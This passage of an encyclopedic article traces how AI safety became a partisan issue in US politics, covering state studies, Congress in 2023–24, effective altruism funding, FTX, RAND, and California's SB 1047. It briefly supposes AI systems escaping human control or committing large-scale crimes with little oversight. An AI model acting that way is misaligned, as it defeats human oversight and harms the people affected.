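# Partisan coding of AI safety in United States politics

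## How a policy issue becomes partisan

AI safety is the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of a powerful system or using one to make mass-casualty weapons. In the United States, politicians of both parties took up the subject together in 2023. Over the next three years, it became associated with a philanthropic movement called effective altruism, President Biden's policies, and particular AI companies and their money. In June 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the news outlet NOTUS that much of the cooperation on AI in Congress had "ground to a halt".

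Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a position as belonging to one party or faction, and so judge it by who holds it. Without partisan coding, a legislator who opposes a safety test for AI models because it looks expensive may change their mind if shown that it is cheap. Coding makes such persuasion harder because it gives the legislator a reason to say no before reading the bill. A rough way to check for coding is to keep the proposal the same, change its backers and see whether support changes. Ma and Miles (2025) did this with trade policy. In two survey experiments, they randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support was significantly lower among respondents who learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party favoured it. Such a signal from a party or its leaders is called a party cue. People have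 had decades to form partisan loyalties on trade, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI.

Elite polarization is division by party among officeholders, donors and activists, regardless of what voters think. On AI, elites appear much more divided by party than voters. Pew Research Center (2025) found 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while members of Congress, as NOTUS sorted them, lean in opposite directions by party. Elites can also polarize without partisan coding. If Republicans and Democrats split over a bill because they have long held different views of regulation, each side may still be judging the bill on what it contains. Votes alone rarely show whether a split comes from partisan coding or from such long-held differences, which is a problem for most of the evidence on this subject.

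An issue can become associated with a faction of a party as well as with a whole party. Among Republicans, the tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who favour light regulation of AI, while the populist right distrusts large technology companies and wants to limit what they do. Accelerationists, who believe that faster AI development with little regulation is best for society, overlap heavily with the tech right.

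### AI safety and its neighbours

Much of what politicians call AI policy has little to do with catastrophic risk, and partisan divisions vary by subject.

AI ethics deals with harm that existing systems do to particular groups, chiefly through bias and discrimination in hiring, insurance, lending or policing. Democrats have been its main supporters, and arguments about racial fairness tend to make it part of a much older conflict between the parties. Child protection covers problems such as AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that give minors dangerous advice, and the parties often vote together on it. The Take It Down Act, which bars publishing intimate images, including AI-made ones, without consent, passed the House 409 to 2.

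Data centers divide politicians more than they divide the public. NOTUS reports that voters in both parties mostly oppose data centers near their homes. In Congress, though, many Republicans talk about building the power plants and transmission lines that AI needs, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has sponsored a moratorium on data centers.

A lopsided vote on fake images is poor evidence of how the same legislators would vote on mandatory tests for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Likewise, a party-line fight over biased insurance software does not show that AI safety is a Democratic cause.

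### Four triggers

States regulated AI before Congress did, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines state legislatures to study how a new issue becomes partisan. It draws on a questionnaire emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, which 129 offices in 44 states answered, and on the hearings, floor debates and votes in four episodes of regulation. Idaho passed a law on bail software in 2019, Illinois regulated AI in hiring in 2019 and again in 2021, and Colorado acted on insurance pricing in 2021 and facial recognition in 2022. The votes ranged from unanimous in Idaho to a straight party-line split over Colorado insurance. The paper identifies four "partisan triggers", features of a bill or debate that can affect whether legislators divide along party lines.

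One factor is how a bill's sponsor defines the problem. Agreement between the parties held when the risk was described in general terms but weakened once someone mentioned race. Idaho's bill concerned pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whom to release before trial. As introduced, it required proof that the software was free of bias. One representative denied that any such bias existed, and a witness for the state's criminal defense lawyers called it a theoretical worry compared with the real unfairness of cash bail. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that the problem was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The amended bill dropped the bias requirement and opened the software's documents to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. A Republican-dominated legislature passed it without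 a dissenting vote. The survey also found agreement on a general description of risk. Asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern.

The choice of policy tool can divide legislators who agree about the problem. In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later an amendment required employers who relied on AI alone to choose candidates for in-person interviews to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Although the amendment had no enforcement provision and a Republican defended it in committee as "dipping our toe in the water", a small group of Republicans voted against it. In the survey 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation of AI, against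 38% of Republicans. Risk assessments, which matter for AI safety, were an exception. 
A law requiring companies to carry them out for certain AI products would have the support of 45% of legislators, with no significant difference between the parties.

Legislators also take cues from the stakeholders who testify. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed Colorado's 2021 insurance bill, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organizations supported it. No academics testified. Legislators had seen this kind of dispute many times before and voted along party lines. When the state took up facial recognition a year later, six academics supported restrictions and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a security trade association and one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. More Republicans voted yes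 than had on the insurance bill. Republican legislators in the survey gave private companies' advice far more weight than Democrats did, but the parties were about equally willing to hear academics on specific questions.

The last trigger is the existing policy area a bill is attached to. Each established area, such as criminal justice or insurance, has its own committees, lobbies and usual arguments, and a new issue placed there inherits them. Policing is a divisive area for AI. In one survey question, 51% of Democratic legislators thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, and Jacobson and colleagues argue that this pairing kept the debate from becoming another dispute about crime. They use the term "subsystem shopping" for the tactic of seeking the most favorable policy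 area.

The Colorado comparison is suggestive, but it cannot show which trigger caused the difference, because the witnesses, the alleged harm, the policy area and the target of the rules all changed between 2021 and 2022. The rules applied to private insurers in 2021 and to public agencies in 2022.

The early bills often escaped party conflict, partly because neither party yet owned the issue, so legislators had no cue to follow. Business was also less united than usual. Idaho's bill owed much to the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, whose members stood to lose money if software led courts to release more defendants without bail. An established industry was asking Republicans to regulate a newer one that had not yet learned to lobby. Some of the agreement was also shallow. A Republican could accept a notification rule because it tacitly approved the use of AI and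 might head off something stricter, while a Democrat could accept it as a first step towards something stricter. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus", which lasts until somebody proposes the next step.

On their account, the window closed for several reasons. AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions. Developers' lobbying grew more coordinated. Bills moved from notice and consent to heavier duties, and risks that had seemed unknown began to feel concrete. This explanation is more conjecture than finding, because the survey and the cases stop in 2022 and the window mostly closed after that.

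The evidence has other weak points. About 2% of the legislators answered, presumably those with more interest in AI than most, and Republicans made up 65% of the sample against 54% of all state legislators. The case studies cover only bills that became law and exclude any that died in a party fight, so the early period may look less partisan than it was. None of the four episodes concerned catastrophic harm. The triggers are a plausible guide to what later happened to AI safety, but the study did not test them on that issue.

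### Roll calls in the statehouses

A second study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (2024) by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, analyses 3,003 individual votes from 32 final-passage roll calls on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Unlike the case studies, its data include bills that never became law. The study first measures how far Democrats and Republicans voted as separate blocs. Early AI votes were less partisan than the average vote on other subjects, but by 2022 they were more partisan than the average.

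Two coders then sorted the bills. They classed bills that protected the public from AI misuse or discrimination as consumer protection, and the rest mostly promoted research and economic growth. Nearly all the difference between the parties was on the consumer protection bills. With other factors held constant, a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes on such a bill and a Republican had an 84% chance. There was no clear party gap on the remaining bills. The difference on consumer protection is real, but most Republicans still voted for most of those bills that reached a final vote.

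Party voting may have grown over time partly because legislatures were voting on more divisive bills, with no change in how members saw any given bill. On the researchers' list, seven of the 14 bills from 2019 dealt with consumer protection, as did six of the seven from 2022. This explanation would fit the account of Jacobson and colleagues well, since it attributes the rise to the content of the proposals. Parinandi and colleagues say they do not offer a causal explanation.

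### Congress in 2023 and 2024

Congress also began with few cues and much curiosity. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified under oath and asked senators to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* recounts that a group was already forming behind the scenes. It had two Democrats, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

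The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, as the four called themselves, arranged three briefings that summer, including the first classified AI briefing for all senators. Nine "AI Insight Forums" followed in the autumn, with more than 150 experts, and one forum was devoted to safeguards against AI risks. The guests included people who would later be hard to bring together. Elon Musk and Altman attended the opening forum along with the president of the AFL-CIO, the country's main labor federation. The October forum on innovation included both Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and prominent accelerationist, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk from AI.

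The senators published their conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page "roadmap" that addressed catastrophic risk. Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and the senators asked committees to work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release. They also wanted committees to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence is and how dangerous it would be. They noted that the term has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The senators supported funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body at the time.

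Nearly every item in the roadmap "encourages" a committee to consider, explore or develop something, rather than directing it to act. The wording also suggests where the senators agreed less. They held that AI must not violate existing civil rights laws and asked committees to look for gaps in how those laws apply. They wrote only that "some have concerns" about unintended bias, and encouraged committees to explore how AI may affect some parts of the population differently. They asked outright for legislation on AI-generated sexual images of children. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, recorded praise from some in industry and a mostly unfriendly reception elsewhere.

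In a parallel effort in the House, Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced a task force on February 20, 2024. Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had each appointed twelve members. Two Californians led it, the Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and the Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair. In December the task force delivered a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that all 24 members had signed on to the recommendations, and he remembered the work as "a really fun experience". Some of the partnership lasted, and Lieu and Obernolte later introduced a joint bill that, according to Lieu's office, would raise penalties for AI-enabled fraud and support whistleblowers who expose AI risks.

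The Illinois case suggests caution about treating these two years as a consensus that later politics destroyed. Members agreed on principles and on further study before they had to vote on a binding duty for AI developers, and agreement is easiest at that stage. Whether the same 24 representatives would have voted for mandatory safety tests in 2024 is unknown.

### How long a policy lasts

How well a policy survives a change of power depends on its legal form. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that executive orders, the written directives presidents use to shape policy, can have real force and still be impermanent. A later president can generally revoke one with a signature and no vote, even on the first day of a new administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives an example from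 labor policy. President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009.

A federal statute is much harder to get. Both chambers must pass it, and a minority in the Senate can block most bills by filibuster, or refusing to let debate end. Ending debate takes three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, and most bills can be filibustered twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself (Congressional Research Service, *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*). Nominations and budget measures need only a simple majority. In the summer of 2026, President Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish the filibuster so they could pass a voter ID bill (Roll Call,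 *The not-so-secret filibuster society*, 2026), but the rule was still in force that December. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027 (Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026), so even if they all vote together, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster.

The president can then sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives at full attendance. A Senate with 56 Democrats would need 11 Republican votes to override a veto. For that reason, even abolishing the filibuster completely might change little before Trump's term ends in 2029, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026).

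These hurdles also protect a law once it passes, because a repeal has to clear them all too. A safety rule in a statute can therefore outlast the coalition that passed it, whereas a president can revoke the same rule if it is in an executive order. But in most years a statute needs votes from both parties, and partisan coding makes those votes harder to get. States can legislate without waiting for Congress, as California tried to do with SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that its governor vetoed. However, Congress can override state laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

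## The reaction against effective altruism after FTX

When Congress took up AI in 2023, much of the money behind AI safety in Washington came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. EA began at Oxford University as a data-driven approach to charity, and its early followers favoured projects such as buying mosquito nets, one of the cheapest known ways to save lives. Many of them later concluded that AI would transform civilization and might end it.

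Effective altruists' reasoning comes partly from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who do not exist yet. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of human extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico feature from the end of 2023, Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, objected that this way of thinking puts a lot of weight on very unlikely dangers. The most ardent effective altruists did not rely on this calculation, because they thought researchers were only months or years from building a superintelligence that nobody could control, which would threaten everyone alive now.

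### Donors, grants and fellows

The movement's main funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI is one of several causes, alongside lead poisoning and economic growth, and Coefficient Giving (2025) puts its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. The Politico feature and an earlier article, Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), list these grants:

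| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley | $5.5 million, then $11 million more | from 2016 |
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million, then $42 million | before its 2019 launch; 2021 |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
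| Center for AI Safety, organizer of a 2023 public letter on extinction risk | $5.2 million | late 2022 |
| RAND Corporation, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI, $10 million for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |

The smallest of these grants, to Horizon, caused the most trouble. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such fellows while they work in government. Congress has few staff with technical training, so offices had good reason to accept the fellows.

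A second large donor appeared in February 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, financed the FTX Future Fund. According to the *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the fund planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. It granted about $100 million, with some $30 million earmarked for AI safety. Bankman-Fried's companies also put $500 million into Anthropic, an AI lab former OpenAI employees had founded a year earlier.

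### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, when customers tried to withdraw money that Bankman-Fried had taken. The fraud came to about $8 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's leaders resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Some people who had already received money feared that the bankruptcy court would claw it back. The loss of the Future Fund made AI safety groups even more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which became the one obvious target for anyone who wanted to attack the field's funding.

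The damage to the movement's reputation lasted longer. Eleven months after the bankruptcy, Bordelon's Politico article about AI advisers in Congress introduced effective altruism as a movement "made famous by disgraced FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried". A crypto fraud has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous, but it does affect how much people trust those who say it is.

Bankman-Fried's political giving added an association with the Democratic Party. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported that he had given Democrats nearly $40 million in the 2022 election cycle, second only to George Soros. Those donations were public, but Semafor reported that he later told the YouTuber Tiffany Fong he had given "about the same amount of money" to Republicans through channels that do not disclose the donor. Fortune (2022) quoted him as saying he did this because reporters are "super liberal" and he "didn't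 want to have that fight". Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023) counted at least $44.6 million in traceable money from FTX's circle to liberal candidates and causes, and at least $23.9 million to Republicans.

Federal prosecutors later wrote in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (Williams, Kudla and colleagues, 2024) that Bankman-Fried and two executives, Ryan Salame and Nishad Singh, gave more than $100 million to politicians of both parties. To conceal the source, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, sent money to the two men, who donated it in their own names. Salame handled the Republican donations. A political consultant called another executive "the center-left face of our spending", and *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars* (Schwartz, 2023) linked that executive to Singh through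 election records. Salame told a confidant that they divided the donations this way because if you give to a Democrat, "no republicans will speak to you", and the reverse is also true.

The donors mostly wanted friendlier rules for cryptocurrency. Salame wrote of removing "anti crypto" politicians from both parties, and prosecutors mentioned Bankman-Fried's other causes only in passing. Conservative media nonetheless treated Bankman-Fried as a Democratic partisan, a mistake he had invited by hiding the half of his donations that went to Republicans. Gizmodo reported that on November 16, 2022, the Fox News host Tucker Carlson asked whether the Democratic Party would have to repay FTX's victims, and misstated $40 million as $40 billion.

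### The fellows in Congress

Bordelon published the article on the fellows on October 13, 2023, while the Senate was holding its AI forums. Its main findings are well documented. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who ran the Senate's AI effort with Majority Leader Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat who was then proposing to require AI companies to get a government license.

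The funder also had close ties to the companies Congress might regulate. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that only looked independent.

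Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI risk and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows. Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that somewhat weakens this defense. According to the document, the program was open to people who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity, and in 2025 he moved his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his foundation.

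The claim that fellows steered legislation rests on inference. An Open Philanthropy web page said that fellows would help draft bills, and photographs showed two of them at a Senate forum. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and Heinrich's said that the senator made the decisions. Outside funding of government staff was also not unusual. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how a philanthropy set up by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, indirectly paid staff in Biden's White House science office. The arrangement was only partly secret, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website and Open Philanthropy published its grants. Staff and legislators may not have known how many of the experts they heard from had the same funder.

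Whether or not the fellowships were an influence operation, they did not favor Democrats. Two of Schumer's three partners with fellows were Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Outlets on each side still presented the story as one about their usual opponents. TYT (2023), a progressive online show, covered it the same day as an example of tech billionaires shaping the rules for tech. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing".

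### The objection from the left

The harshest critics in Bordelon's article were academics who study the harms of existing AI. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction". He also thought Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest, so a law about hypothetical disasters would take the place of one about discrimination.

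Several Democrats agreed. At a House hearing that October, Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina said that existential risks should not be "elevated over concrete, tangible concerns" such as equity and privacy. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said he worried about both kinds of risk but stressed "the immediacy" of AI already in use, such as résumé-sorting tools. Vice President Kamala Harris criticized the narrow focus on existential risk at the British government's AI safety summit in November. All three are Black, which Safiya Noble, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, found unsurprising because Black communities bear most of AI's present harms. Representative Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who would soon co-chair the House task force, wondered why so few of the people warning him about catastrophe asked for rules on facial recognition.

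Some Republicans sounded more alarmed than these Democrats. Senator Mitt Romney of Utah said he was closer to being "terrified" of AI than to expecting it to improve the world, and Rounds said the thought of AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night. The movement also had a defender on the right, Samuel Hammond, an economist at the same think tank as Graves. He dismissed the complaint about present harms as "DEI-style 'woke' politics" and said Washington could work on both kinds of risk at once.

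RAND and Open Philanthropy also rejected the idea that one concern had to crowd out the other. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said critics had once called its work on pandemics speculative, and that after COVID it wished it had done more. Berger argued that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be thin, and that this alone does not make the worry unfounded. His argument answers the charge of science fiction better than it answers Venkatasubramanian's point about the attention span of Congress. The senators' May 2024 roadmap does not settle the matter, because it covered both subjects without committing Congress to either.

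The critics' other argument was that licensing would reduce competition. Raji said a licensing law would suit the few companies able to comply and that it "entrenches them even further". Altman had asked Congress for licensing, which made the suspicion easy to believe. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The licensing framework then before the Senate came from Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, neither of whom was known for supporting large tech companies. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources and so would help everyone smaller.

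Both sides could be right about different companies. A start-up building modest models gains if only its larger rivals face the rules, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI has to pay for compliance when it can least afford to. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, said in the Politico feature that many effective altruists think it is safer to have a few closely watched developers than many. They may therefore accept a concentrated industry for the sake of safety, even if nobody profits from it.

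### Accelerationists and "doomers"

Three days after Bordelon's article, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Andreessen argued that AI could save lives by finding cures and preventing car crashes, so people who slow it down are responsible for deaths that it would have prevented. 404 Media quoted him as writing that impeding AI "is a form of murder". The argument works only if the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is small, since otherwise haste would kill people too, and the two sides disagree about the size of that risk.

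The manifesto also listed "enemies", by which Andreessen meant bad ideas. The list began with "existential risk" and also included "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "social responsibility". It grouped effective altruists with the academics who were calling them a distraction, and tied AI safety to environmental and corporate-responsibility causes that conservatives already disliked. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that Andreessen would have had a powerful case without the list.

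Andreessen was not yet speaking for Republicans in 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Schumer listened to him and that he would be a star guest at the senator's next forum. He moved to Trump later. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopedia entry on the essay, cites a New York Times report that Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires, which is unrelated to AI safety, prompted the move.

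With the manifesto, an existing online movement gained a well-known sponsor. Its members called themselves "effective accelerationists", a play on effective altruism. They had allies with commercial reasons to object to safety rules. Meta and IBM were investing in open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify, and which some effective altruists wanted to restrict. In December 2023 the two companies launched an international consortium to promote open-source AI. IBM's head of government affairs, Chris Padilla, told reporters that open-source developers were "furious" and believed in "a cabal to kill open-source AI".

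Their opponents came to be called "doomers," older internet slang for people who expected collapse from causes such as oil shortages. In AI circles the word at first described a forecast. Émile Torres, a philosopher who had left effective altruism and become one of its fiercest critics, used it in the Politico feature for people "very confident" that superintelligence would annihilate everyone by default. The meaning soon widened. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* applied it to the new U.S. AI Safety Institute and to RAND. One of its examples was Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the institute and had put the chance of doom at 50% once AI reaches human level, which is alarming but does not fit Torres's definition. By then the word referred to people's associations as much as their predictions. It was also not partisan, since the Daily Beast is a left-leaning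 outlet.

Some researchers reacted by dropping the movement's vocabulary, a small example of how partisan coding starts. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of technical systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he no longer described his field as AI safety because it was "a tainted word now". He continued the same work but changed what he called it so that people would not take him for an effective altruist.

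### The OpenAI board

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman got his job back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and both lost their seats. Toner worked at CSET and had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy. McCauley held a part-time post at RAND and supported the movement.

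Investors and accelerationists quickly blamed effective altruism for Altman's firing. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI and a donor to Democrats, wrote in the technology publication The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have set back the benefits of AI. The charge rested largely on some directors' ties to the movement. A law firm's review for the new board, completed in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety played some part in the dispute. But no evidence has emerged that the directors acted for the movement or wanted to halt AI development.

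The episode may have harmed AI safety more than anything Bordelon reported. A Senate fellow's influence is hard to see, but here two people associated with effective altruism helped bring the best-known AI company close to collapse and gave the public almost no explanation. Accelerationists took this as proof of what such people would do with power. Neither political party had a stake in the outcome.

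### RAND and the House Science Committee

In December the attacks reached federal policy. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, worked in the Biden White House and joined a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. Bordelon had reported in October that a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, sent out a detailed AI licensing proposal in April 2023. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal was unfinished.

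In his next article, in mid-December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30. They had contributed especially to the section requiring developers of powerful models to report to the government. Before the signing, Matheny had told a staff meeting that RAND's analyses "informed" a "key executive action". An unnamed AI researcher, whose words the conservative site Liberty Nation repeated, said RAND had gone from technical assistance to an "influence operation". RAND's spokesperson said it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions, and that sharing research with policymakers is what RAND does.

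RAND's help with the order is therefore not in dispute. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy's $15.5 million bought that help. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House and already held these views, so they probably did not need the grants to be heard. The money may have paid for more staff and more drafts without changing anyone's mind. That would still be enough to support the critics' case, because it gives one donor's priorities more weight in policy than they would otherwise have.

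On December 14, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency setting up the AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told the committee in November that they planned to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, apparently without competition, but then did not mention the plan at a public session or a later briefing. The members also criticized the quality of the field's research, writing that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

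The members did not name the two groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two unnamed people, but the committee declined to confirm this. The letter did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that had not been peer reviewed. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not made any decisions.

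The signers were three Republicans (Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte) and three Democrats (Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee), according to Foushee's office in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Some signers supported funding the institute despite their distrust of the researchers. *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), from Stevens' office, records that ten weeks later the two led a request for $10 million to set up the institute, which Lofgren also signed. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had made the same request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

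### The charge becomes Republican

In September 2024, two months before the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, used this material to make a case against Democrats in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Much of his evidence came from Bordelon's reporting on the drafting, the grants, the fellows, and the ties to Anthropic and OpenAI. Cruz misstated some of it. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but the money had gone from Moskovitz to the companies.

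Cruz drew a new conclusion, that AI safety was a successor to what Republicans regarded as the Biden administration's campaign to censor social media. Raji and Stretton had seen it as an industry protecting itself. Cruz called NIST's safety standards "woke" and took Harris's broad definition of AI risk, which included disinformation and threats to vulnerable groups, as evidence that "safety" meant control of speech. Harris had broadened the definition partly to criticize the existential-risk camp, but Cruz treated her agenda and that camp's as one project. He added that people in charge of these organizations and companies were funding Harris's presidential campaign.

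This fits one of the triggers that Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where a new issue takes on the existing disputes in the policy area it enters. Neither party had a natural side in the argument over which AI risks deserve attention, but content moderation had divided Republicans and Democrats for years. In the same months, opponents of California's SB 1047 were using the older complaints about doomers and large labs, and in 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, made similar accusations against Anthropic.

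The conflict-of-interest charge has persisted. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used public records to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had recruited Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's CSET to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

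## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

The first major fight in the United States over a law to prevent AI catastrophes was mostly among Democrats. On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each chamber of the California legislature, which passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29.

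The bill would have had effects beyond California. Newsom said 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, and the bill covered any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, predicted it would become a de facto national standard because Congress had not acted.

### What the bill required

Wiener aimed the bill at models more powerful than any then known to exist, and identified them by the computing power used to train them. An early version set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations made during training, according to a California State Senate committee's analysis. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same number. The early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one of that size. Because developers keep getting the same performance out of less computing,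 that clause could eventually have covered fairly small companies. Legislators replaced it with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million, which would exempt a start-up even if falling prices let it afford 10^26 operations.

The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon made with a model's help, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and crimes on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight.

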